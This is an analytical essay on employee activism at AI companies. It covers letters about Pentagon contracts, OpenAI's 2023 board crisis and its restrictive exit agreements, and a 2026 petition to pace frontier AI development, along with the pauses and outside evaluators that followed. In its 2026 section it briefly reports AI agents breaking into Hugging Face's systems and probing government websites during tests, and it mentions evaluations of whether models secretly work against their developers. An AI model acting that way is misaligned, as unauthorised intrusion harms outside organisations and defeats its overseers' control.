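While the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic, it was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, competitors that stood to take business from Anthropic. Google and OpenAI employees wrote an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to "stand together" and keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

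The number of signatures on the letter grew quickly. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* eventually put the total at nearly a thousand.

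The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same two limits. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position, so he might argue for them inside the company. According to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*, workers at Amazon and Microsoft signed similar letters.

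Some employees supported Anthropic in court, where a brief from 38 people working on AI argued that the government's actions would discourage experts from openly discussing the technology's dangers. Retired senior military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups and technology trade associations also filed briefs on Anthropic's side. The America First Policy Institute says it filed the only brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, where the government won. Unlike legislators, who have to care how many people support each side, judges are supposed to ignore that number.

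### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement, although it had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits. The agreement allowed the government "all lawful use" of OpenAI's models. Some employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's hardware and robotics work, left. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

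Altman is unlikely to have apologised without the criticism, but its effect on the contract is less clear. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to include some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, but warned that OpenAI had published only a small part of it and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee. Nolan does not report whether OpenAI obtained the guarantee before or after the protests. If the original contract included it, the protests may have produced only an apology, which would make this a symbolic response.

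The boycott's contribution is just as uncertain. Nolan gives no figures for how many people left ChatGPT or moved to Claude. Staff and customers objected at the same time, so it is hard to tell which group worried Altman more.

Google's agreement came about two months later. After news of the likely deal leaked, more than 560 employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. They included more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. The employees argued that harmful uses could occur on classified networks without their knowledge. Google went ahead with the deal anyway and told them that it "proudly" works with the US military.

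The protesters got little from the contract. It says that Gemini, Google's AI model, "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But experts told Nolan that the contract gives the Pentagon no enforceable duty to respect those limits, and Bullock thinks it requires Google to remove technical safeguards that obstruct a lawful use. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called it "shameful". By early May, the staff letter had about a thousand signatures, and the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune hoped only that it might persuade Google to be more open about the contract.

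Google may have avoided more criticism because OpenAI had agreed to its terms first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, judged Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence, yet they attracted less public attention. By then, reporters and customers had already spent weeks arguing about military AI. A company that waits until a competitor has been criticized may be able to sign weaker terms with less damage to its reputation.

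### Why the results differed

Google's executives did not want a limit on military use, and they could justify that position more easily in 2026 than in 2018. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms, so Google could present its agreement as normal for the industry. It could also cite what happened to Anthropic as evidence that refusing was risky.

Google had deleted its weapons pledge a year before Anthropic's dispute became public, so it was already moving towards military work. Fear of the Pentagon therefore does not fully explain its decision. The threat may have affected how much Google conceded in the contract, but neither side has disclosed evidence of this.

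Anthropic's limits had been in its military terms from the start, so public support does not explain why the company adopted them. The staff letter did not produce Amodei's refusal either, since it had only a few hundred signatures the day after he announced the refusal. Support may have helped him hold out once the punishment began, but he would also have found it embarrassing to abandon a position he had just described as a matter of conscience. Even so, he and Michael kept emailing until 4 March and might have agreed on compromise wording if Hegseth had waited.

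Customers pushed Anthropic in different directions. People who boycotted ChatGPT rewarded Anthropic's refusal if they switched to Claude, while the businesses that contacted Anthropic about the designation worried about the consequences of working with the company. Business customers probably had more influence, because a single one could be worth millions of dollars a year.

The dispute did not stop Anthropic from selling shares to the public in November at a price that valued it at almost $2 trillion, according to the CNBC interview that Freedom Bunker quotes. Investors may have admired its stand or simply expected Claude to make money despite it. Either way, the sale shows that a large developer can refuse the Pentagon and still raise money, though a smaller company facing the same boycott might not last long enough to win in court. Google dropped its pledge after more than six years,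 so nine months of resistance is too short to tell whether Anthropic's limits will last longer.

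## OpenAI's board crisis and exit agreements, 2023 and 2024

An earlier letter from OpenAI's employees had far more effect than the one supporting Anthropic. In November 2023, nearly all of them threatened to resign after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back within two days of their letter. The directors believed they were protecting OpenAI's mission, but they never told the public what Altman had done wrong. Six months later, a reporter revealed that OpenAI was threatening departing employees with the loss of their shares to stop them criticising it, and the company backed down within a week.

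### Five days in November

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled both, and its independent directors held no shares. Altman presented this arrangement as a safeguard, telling Bloomberg in 2023 that "the board can fire me," as Piper recalled in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024).

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that the directors had lost confidence in him. They gave no example of anything he had hidden or misstated.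 They appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and said they expected a "seamless transition".

Other people quickly offered the missing explanation for Altman's removal. According to Fortune (2023), Vinod Khosla, an early investor, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", a philanthropic movement to which Toner had ties. Greg Brockman, who had lost his position as chairman, resigned in protest. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly began planning at once to get Altman reinstated. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, which also relied on it for computing power.

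Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad* reproduces private messages from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that show how the staff letter came about. On the evening of Sunday 19 November, Murati told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. They wanted to replace her that night with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. When Altman asked whether the team should send the board a letter, she said it wouldn't matter because "they don't care if everyone quits".

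By midnight Altman planned to try to recover the company with his colleagues and, if that failed, to start again with them at Microsoft. He told Murati that staff needed "a petition of everyone saying they will quit and join". At 1:16 a.m. she asked Nadella to confirm that Microsoft would hire all of OpenAI's employees at the same pay, and a few hours later he did. She told him that the organisers were removing this assurance from the public letter and passing it on privately.

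The letter had nearly 500 signatures early on Monday. By the end of the day, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They threatened to move to Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated Altman and resigned. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), they also claimed the board had said that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. A director might defend that position because the nonprofit existed to make AI benefit humanity, not to preserve a company, but it was a poor argument to make to employees whose jobs depended on that company.

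Staff also had shares to protect, which might have become almost worthless if the company had collapsed. A pending sale would let them cash in some of those shares, and in February 2024 it valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Nadella's assurance made the threat to leave more believable, because they could now carry it out without losing their salaries. Microsoft stood to do well either way. It would get the staff if the board held firm, and it had signalled that it would not oppose Altman's return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

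The 97% figure is weak evidence of whether the directors were right about Altman, because most signatories did not know what he had allegedly done and the company's most senior managers were asking them to sign. Employees who refused also risked having to explain their refusal to Altman if he came back.

Murati was the first to sign, although she had told the board about problems with Altman's management, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) (in Chinese), which draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Toner later testified that Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, also signed and said he had never intended to harm OpenAI.

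The two sides reached a deal on the evening of Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep his seat. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined the board. Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board. A week later, Altman wrote to staff that "we didn't lose a single employee".

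The directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his successor. They needed Murati, the staff or Microsoft to accept the decision, but had given none of them a reason they could repeat in public.

### What the directors said later

On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. Fortune (2026) reported that at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, she described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and said there was "no one single cause". Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

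According to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Mint's *Why was Sam Altman fired by OpenAI in 2023?*, Sutskever and several colleagues compiled about 70 pages of internal messages and personnel documents. Sutskever sent the resulting memos to three directors as disappearing messages. The memos alleged, among other things, that Altman had deceived people about internal safety procedures. Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

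Altman rejects this account. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board". He has also said he was ready to accept his dismissal until others fought back. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, thinks the New Yorker's reporting contradicts this. Altman's messages to Murati fit both versions. He offered to "just walk away" early on Sunday evening, but by midnight he was urging her to organise a petition.

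The board could have told the public that directors had learned about the company's most important product from social media, a complaint anyone would understand. But publishing the rest of its evidence would probably have exposed the executives who supplied it, and Sutskever's use of disappearing messages suggests that he was worried about being found out. A pattern of many small incidents is also hard to explain in a press release. The staff might still have wanted Altman back after reading all 70 pages, but they would have known what he was accused of.

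The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the previous board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The directors had authority to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal". WilmerHale also found that they had acted hastily, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

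This weakens the popular story that the board fired Altman to stop a dangerous product. It is still compatible with Sutskever's memos, because directors can worry that a chief executive is misleading them about safety procedures without thinking any particular product is unsafe. The review deserves some caution because Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board in the deal that restored Altman. WilmerHale also gave its findings only orally, according to the New Yorker, so outsiders can't compare the summary with a full report.

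### The exit agreements

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in mid-May 2024. The team studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike at first announced only "I resigned." On 17 May he said that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to NBC Los Angeles.

The same day, Vox published Kelsey Piper's report on why former employees said so little. OpenAI asked people who left to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which for many was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that year, refused to sign and said he had given up what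 would probably have been a huge sum.

OpenAI first replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised on Saturday 18 May. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity and said the company was already changing it. He wrote that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

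On Wednesday 22 May, Vox published documents that made this harder to believe. Kwon had signed a separation letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days or lose vested shares. The incorporation papers of the company that held OpenAI's equity gave it broad power to take shares back. All three signatures on the papers, dated 10 April 2023, were Altman's. Executives sometimes sign long documents without reading them closely, so the signatures don't prove that he knew about the clauses, but they show that he approved them, which is worse than missing a colleague's mistake.

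Piper also showed that the company had used the clauses to pressure employees. When one asked for more time to consult a lawyer, OpenAI replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". A representative told another that refusing to sign "could impact your equity". When a third hired a lawyer and still would not sign, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his shares and warned him instead that he could not take part in future sales. OpenAI was a private company, so its employees could usually sell shares only when it organised a sale. Shares he could never sell would have been worth little to him, even though OpenAI could truthfully say it had not taken them.

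Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, answered staff questions about the agreements at a meeting that Wednesday. By that evening OpenAI had promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. On Thursday 23 May it wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel" their vested shares, and released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exceptions were people whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them.

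Vox's first report almost certainly caused OpenAI to release former employees from restrictions in their exit agreements. Kwon's message suggests that OpenAI might have corrected its forms for future departures anyway, but nothing indicates that it planned to contact people who had already signed. It is harder to tell whether the executives were responding to outsiders or to their own employees, who began raising concerns after reading the report. Employees with shares might one day face the same choice, so the shares that had given them a reason to support Altman against the board in 2023 gave them a reason to support his critics in 2024.

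OpenAI's concession was limited. The company told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell their equity at the same price as others and that it did not expect this to change, which was not a promise. Its incorporation papers still gave it discretion over who could sell. Former employees could now say that OpenAI was reckless, but their confidentiality agreements still prevented them from disclosing much of the evidence.

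### "A Right to Warn"

Twelve days after the release, 13 current and former employees of AI companies sought broader protections in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo and their co-signatories argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account while governments could not. They asked companies to accept four principles, shown here beside what OpenAI had done by that summer.

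| What the letter asked for | What OpenAI had done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| No bans on criticism about risks, and no threats to vested benefits | Dropped its standard non-disparagement clause and released most former staff | Release from mutual agreements, and a firm promise on share sales |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Created an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors after the WilmerHale review | A stated route to regulators or an independent body |
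| Freedom to raise concerns publicly, while protecting trade secrets | Allowed most former staff to criticise it again | A clear line between trade secrets and information about risks |
| No retaliation for disclosing confidential information about risks when other channels have failed | Nothing in the May changes | All of it |

Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Nanda was the only current employee of any company to give his name, and all four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Six months earlier, 747 OpenAI employees had signed a letter threatening to quit, with the support of the company's leaders. The new letter criticised those leaders. OpenAI had also dismissed a safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner,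 in April 2024.

Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter, but it caused much less trouble for OpenAI than Vox's documents had. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying news coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements might have stopped them from saying more. If so, they needed public support to win the right to disclose evidence, but had little to persuade the public with until they could disclose it.

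OpenAI had meanwhile responded to criticism of its safety practices with a new Safety and Security Committee, which it announced along with the start of training for its next frontier model. VentureBeat reported that many of the committee's members were already on the board. The committee might have improved the company's decisions, but it did not give employees the outside channel that the letter requested.

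The signatories had more success with legislators. Their letter influenced the whistleblower clauses in California's SB 1047, and in September 2024 William Saunders, a signatory who had left OpenAI, attached the letter to his US Senate testimony. Saunders (2024) told senators he had resigned because he "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions by itself, and he asked for independent oversight and mandatory transparency.

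By 2026, the strongest protections for employees at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were the whistleblower clauses in California's SB 53. OpenAI also seems to have tolerated some open criticism without a written rule. Joshua Achiam kept his job after publicly objecting to the company's subpoenas in 2025. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that staff could disagree openly until the company dismissed the three of them in October 2026. But tolerance is less reliable than a contract, because managers can withdraw it without telling anyone where the new limits are.

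### The superalignment team's computing power

When OpenAI set up its superalignment team in 2023, it said it would commit 20% of its computing power to the work over four years. This was an unusually concrete safety commitment. Researchers need computing power to run experiments on large models, and the company can't use that same capacity for training or serving a product.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, after Sutskever and Leike left, and moved some of its members to other groups. Leike said it had become clear to him that management did not intend to provide the promised resources, according to Fortune (2024). A separate Fortune article (2024) stated as fact that OpenAI "never followed through". Brockman replied for himself and Altman that the company had "raised awareness of the risks and opportunities of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally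 smarter than people). This statement did not address how much computing power the team had received.

The promise also left the amount and timing of the computing power unclear. If a company has 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubles it every year, a fifth of each year's total adds up to 300 units over four years, but a fifth of what it had at the start is only 20. OpenAI could also have planned to provide most of the computing power in the final year, so a shortage in the first year would not strictly have broken the promise. Disbanding the team made that defence much weaker, though OpenAI could still say that safety research elsewhere in the company counted towards the promise.

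OpenAI repaired its exit agreements in six days partly because it only had to give up a threat that it said it had never carried out. Former employees could check their own letters to see whether it had kept its word. By contrast, providing a fifth of its computing power would have slowed its products, and only people inside the company could measure whether it had done so. The public could understand Leike's complaint, but he had no evidence to show them that was comparable to Altman's three signatures.

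## The 2026 staff petition and the slowdowns that followed

In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research, and Anthropic promised to stop building more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026. Over the next nine months, more than 1,300 AI workers signed a petition about slowing AI development, OpenAI paused some of its training and shelved a model, and Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Staff had been asking for caution before most of these decisions, but the public was also alarmed, and both companies had found that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

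### The promise Anthropic withdrew

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risks. The company defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI.

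On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) published a third version of the policy without that commitment. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises an article in TIME, reports that Dario Amodei and the board approved the new version unanimously, and that the company promised instead to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "unilateral commitments" made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

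Anthropic also gave a political reason. In a passage that Firstpost quotes, the company said governments now put competitiveness and growth first, while talk of safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". Most adults in the Annenberg survey, taken in the same weeks, wanted more regulation, but that opinion was mostly latent, so Anthropic could fairly describe Washington as uninterested. Weak public demand made the promise easier to drop, but competition is still the most likely cause of the change, because the old policy might have forced the company to stop training while OpenAI carried on.

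Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if rivals made no similar promises, so revising it did not break its word. But a promise to pause matters most when rivals are moving fast, and Anthropic decided it could not keep its promise under those conditions. The new policy came out on the day Hegseth met with Amodei, and news coverage of Anthropic that week was probably more about the military limits it refused to drop than about the policy change.

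### A petition the executives signed

On 4 June Anthropic talked about pauses again, this time for the whole industry. It was the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that, during a test, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

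A week later, workers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and some smaller companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the work of designing and training the next ones. They warned that this could speed up progress until nobody understood or controlled the results, and said competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

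The signers were not yet asking any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one, with a third party to support it when the time came (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The statement had 1,224 signatures a day after its release, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and more than 1,300 by early September. Mowshowitz reproduces a count from the first evening, which takes each company's size from LinkedIn.

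| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares are tiny compared with the 97% of OpenAI's staff who demanded Sam Altman's return in 2023. They probably understate support among researchers, because the totals include all employees and Mowshowitz thinks the organisers focused on senior people. Amodei, Kaplan and three other Anthropic co-founders signed. Kaplan had defended dropping the pause promise five months earlier. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, along with Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing.

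### Was it pressure on the companies?

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition. The day after it appeared, Altman told reporters in Washington that OpenAI had helped shape its language, Axios reported. The petition is poor evidence that staff forced either company to do anything, because the executives agreed with the request and some of them signed it. The Google employees who wrote against Project Maven in 2018, by contrast, wanted something their executives had refused.

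The request also required no sacrifice from the companies. Each developer might prefer that everyone slow down, but a developer that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to the others. An executive can therefore sincerely support a rule for everyone and still refuse to slow down first. The signers addressed the U.S. government because only governments could make such a rule and check that competitors obeyed it.

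Executives also had a commercial reason to want clear rules. Over the previous two months, the Trump administration had restricted several frontier models with little explanation, according to Nolan. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. An agreed international procedure might cause more delays, but companies could at least plan for them.

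Mowshowitz thinks the organisers got as much as they could. The petition asked only for preparation and was vague about the dangers, so people who disagreed about whether a slowdown was necessary could all sign it. Nate Soares, whose criticism he quotes, thinks they gave up too much. Soares objects that the opening words "To realize AI's potential" treat AI as a good thing that needs some care, when many experts think it could destroy civilisation. He also doubts that security measures or oversight would restrain an AI that was improving itself.

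The petition may have affected the staff more than the executives. In June 2024, all four current OpenAI employees who signed "A Right to Warn" did so anonymously. Two years later, hundreds signed this petition, nearly all presumably under their own names. Several went well beyond its wording, which is much safer to do when the chief scientist has also signed it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development".

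The Hugging Face incident probably led some people to sign, but a week is a short time for staff at rival companies to agree on wording, so the organisers may well have started earlier. David Krueger, an AI researcher quoted by Nolan, guessed that many signers were acting on "a general sense of uneasiness" that had several sources.

### Coxon's resignation and the September pledges

Jacob Coxon, who had researched model training at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, publicly resigned in the second week of September. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the industry was "gambling with our lives". He believed that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing because they trusted no competitor to be as careful. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan,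 2026) reports that earlier resignations of this kind had mostly been aimed at OpenAI.

Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Stating the fear plainly made it easier for others to do the same, as Soares had predicted, and within days researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind posted similar warnings.

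*The New York Times* interviewed a dozen employees across the companies for an article that *The Irish Times* republished. Six of them said that some workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. One Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, "Jacob took the group chat public." Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments" and encouraged those who stayed in their jobs to think about the leverage this gave them.

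On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and he feared that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

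1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

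Anthropic committed to the first step by itself. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Altman said he agreed about pacing, which had been "a primary topic" at OpenAI in recent weeks. He promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access.

Amodei published the essay less than a week after Coxon resigned, but Coxon probably did not change his mind. Both companies were already moving in this direction. In June, Anthropic had asked for a way to pause, and in July Amodei had signed the petition. On the Sunday before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had also published a post supporting voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. Coxon's resignation and the staff messages that followed more plausibly explain why Amodei published when he did, and perhaps why he added something that Anthropic would do alone. A statement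 of concern had been enough in July, but by September his own senior staff were publicly agreeing with Coxon, who had called the company irresponsible.

Members of Congress were also calling for investigations, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the common readings of the essay, though he chooses to take Amodei at his word. Warning that the industry might cause a catastrophe could deter investors. But both companies would have to disclose serious risks in their prospectuses anyway, as Nolan points out, so Amodei gave up little by discussing them first. He also wanted governments to require the same access from competitors.

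The second and third steps depended on governments. President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and a Chinese state newspaper called the plan an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto. Companies also worried that agreeing among themselves to slow down would break antitrust law, according to The Irish Times. Letting evaluators in was the only promise Amodei and Altman could keep without anyone's permission.

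### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI had already stopped some work by then. Altman said he had felt the Hugging Face breach "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios. OpenAI also deactivated the unreleased research model involved and restricted access to it. In mid-August the company announced a two-week pause in training meant to prepare its latest models for release, Axios reported separately. On 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, the model it released to the public in early September.

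Nolan attributes the two companies' pauses partly to growing concern among their staff. But the incident alone could explain them. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, and any company that discovers something like that has to stop and find out what happened. A two-week pause is also about as long as an investigation might take.

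Late in September, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This response was stronger than the one in August because it set a condition for restarting, although OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the condition.

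The company's most expensive decision that autumn was to halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. It did so because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. Public campaigners could not have asked for this because they had no access to the test results. Internal safety advocacy worked as it is supposed to, with researchers taking evidence about a particular product to executives who could still stop its release.

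Public alarm may still have helped the researchers. After two months of news about AI hacking, another incident would have damaged OpenAI far more than it would have in the spring, and, as in the earlier worked example, the researchers could show that one was likely. No one can know whether the same test results would have stopped the model a year earlier, when fewer people were watching and OpenAI was not preparing a share sale.

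Both companies kept releasing models. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. The launch was consistent with the essay, in which he wrote that pacing did not mean halting training and that progress would "still seem fast", but it also shows that the essay by itself required Anthropic to change little.

### What the evaluators may see

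Anthropic and OpenAI were both worried about trade secrets and at first sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report. A detail that a company wants to hide from competitors may also be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. Anthropic became more flexible as talks went on, and that autumn it gave six employees of the nonprofit METR office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams.

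Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity group reviewing part of a risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

In one early result, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. The finding was uncomfortable for a company whose chief executive was calling for slower progress, but investors would welcome it, so it doesn't show how Anthropic would react to a finding that hurt its business.

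On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups. The table compares them with METR's agreement at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to and can withhold information |
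| METR, at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | What is missing from OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

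Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not independent if the company under investigation decides much of what investigators see. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but evaluators and researchers made similar complaints. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, whereas an employee can do both.

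The rules on conversations matter most to insiders. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before they discuss anything of substance. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A researcher worried about a model would therefore have to let managers know before giving evaluators any details. This comes a month after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The terms do not provide the anonymous route to an independent body that the signatories of "A Right to Warn" requested in 2024.

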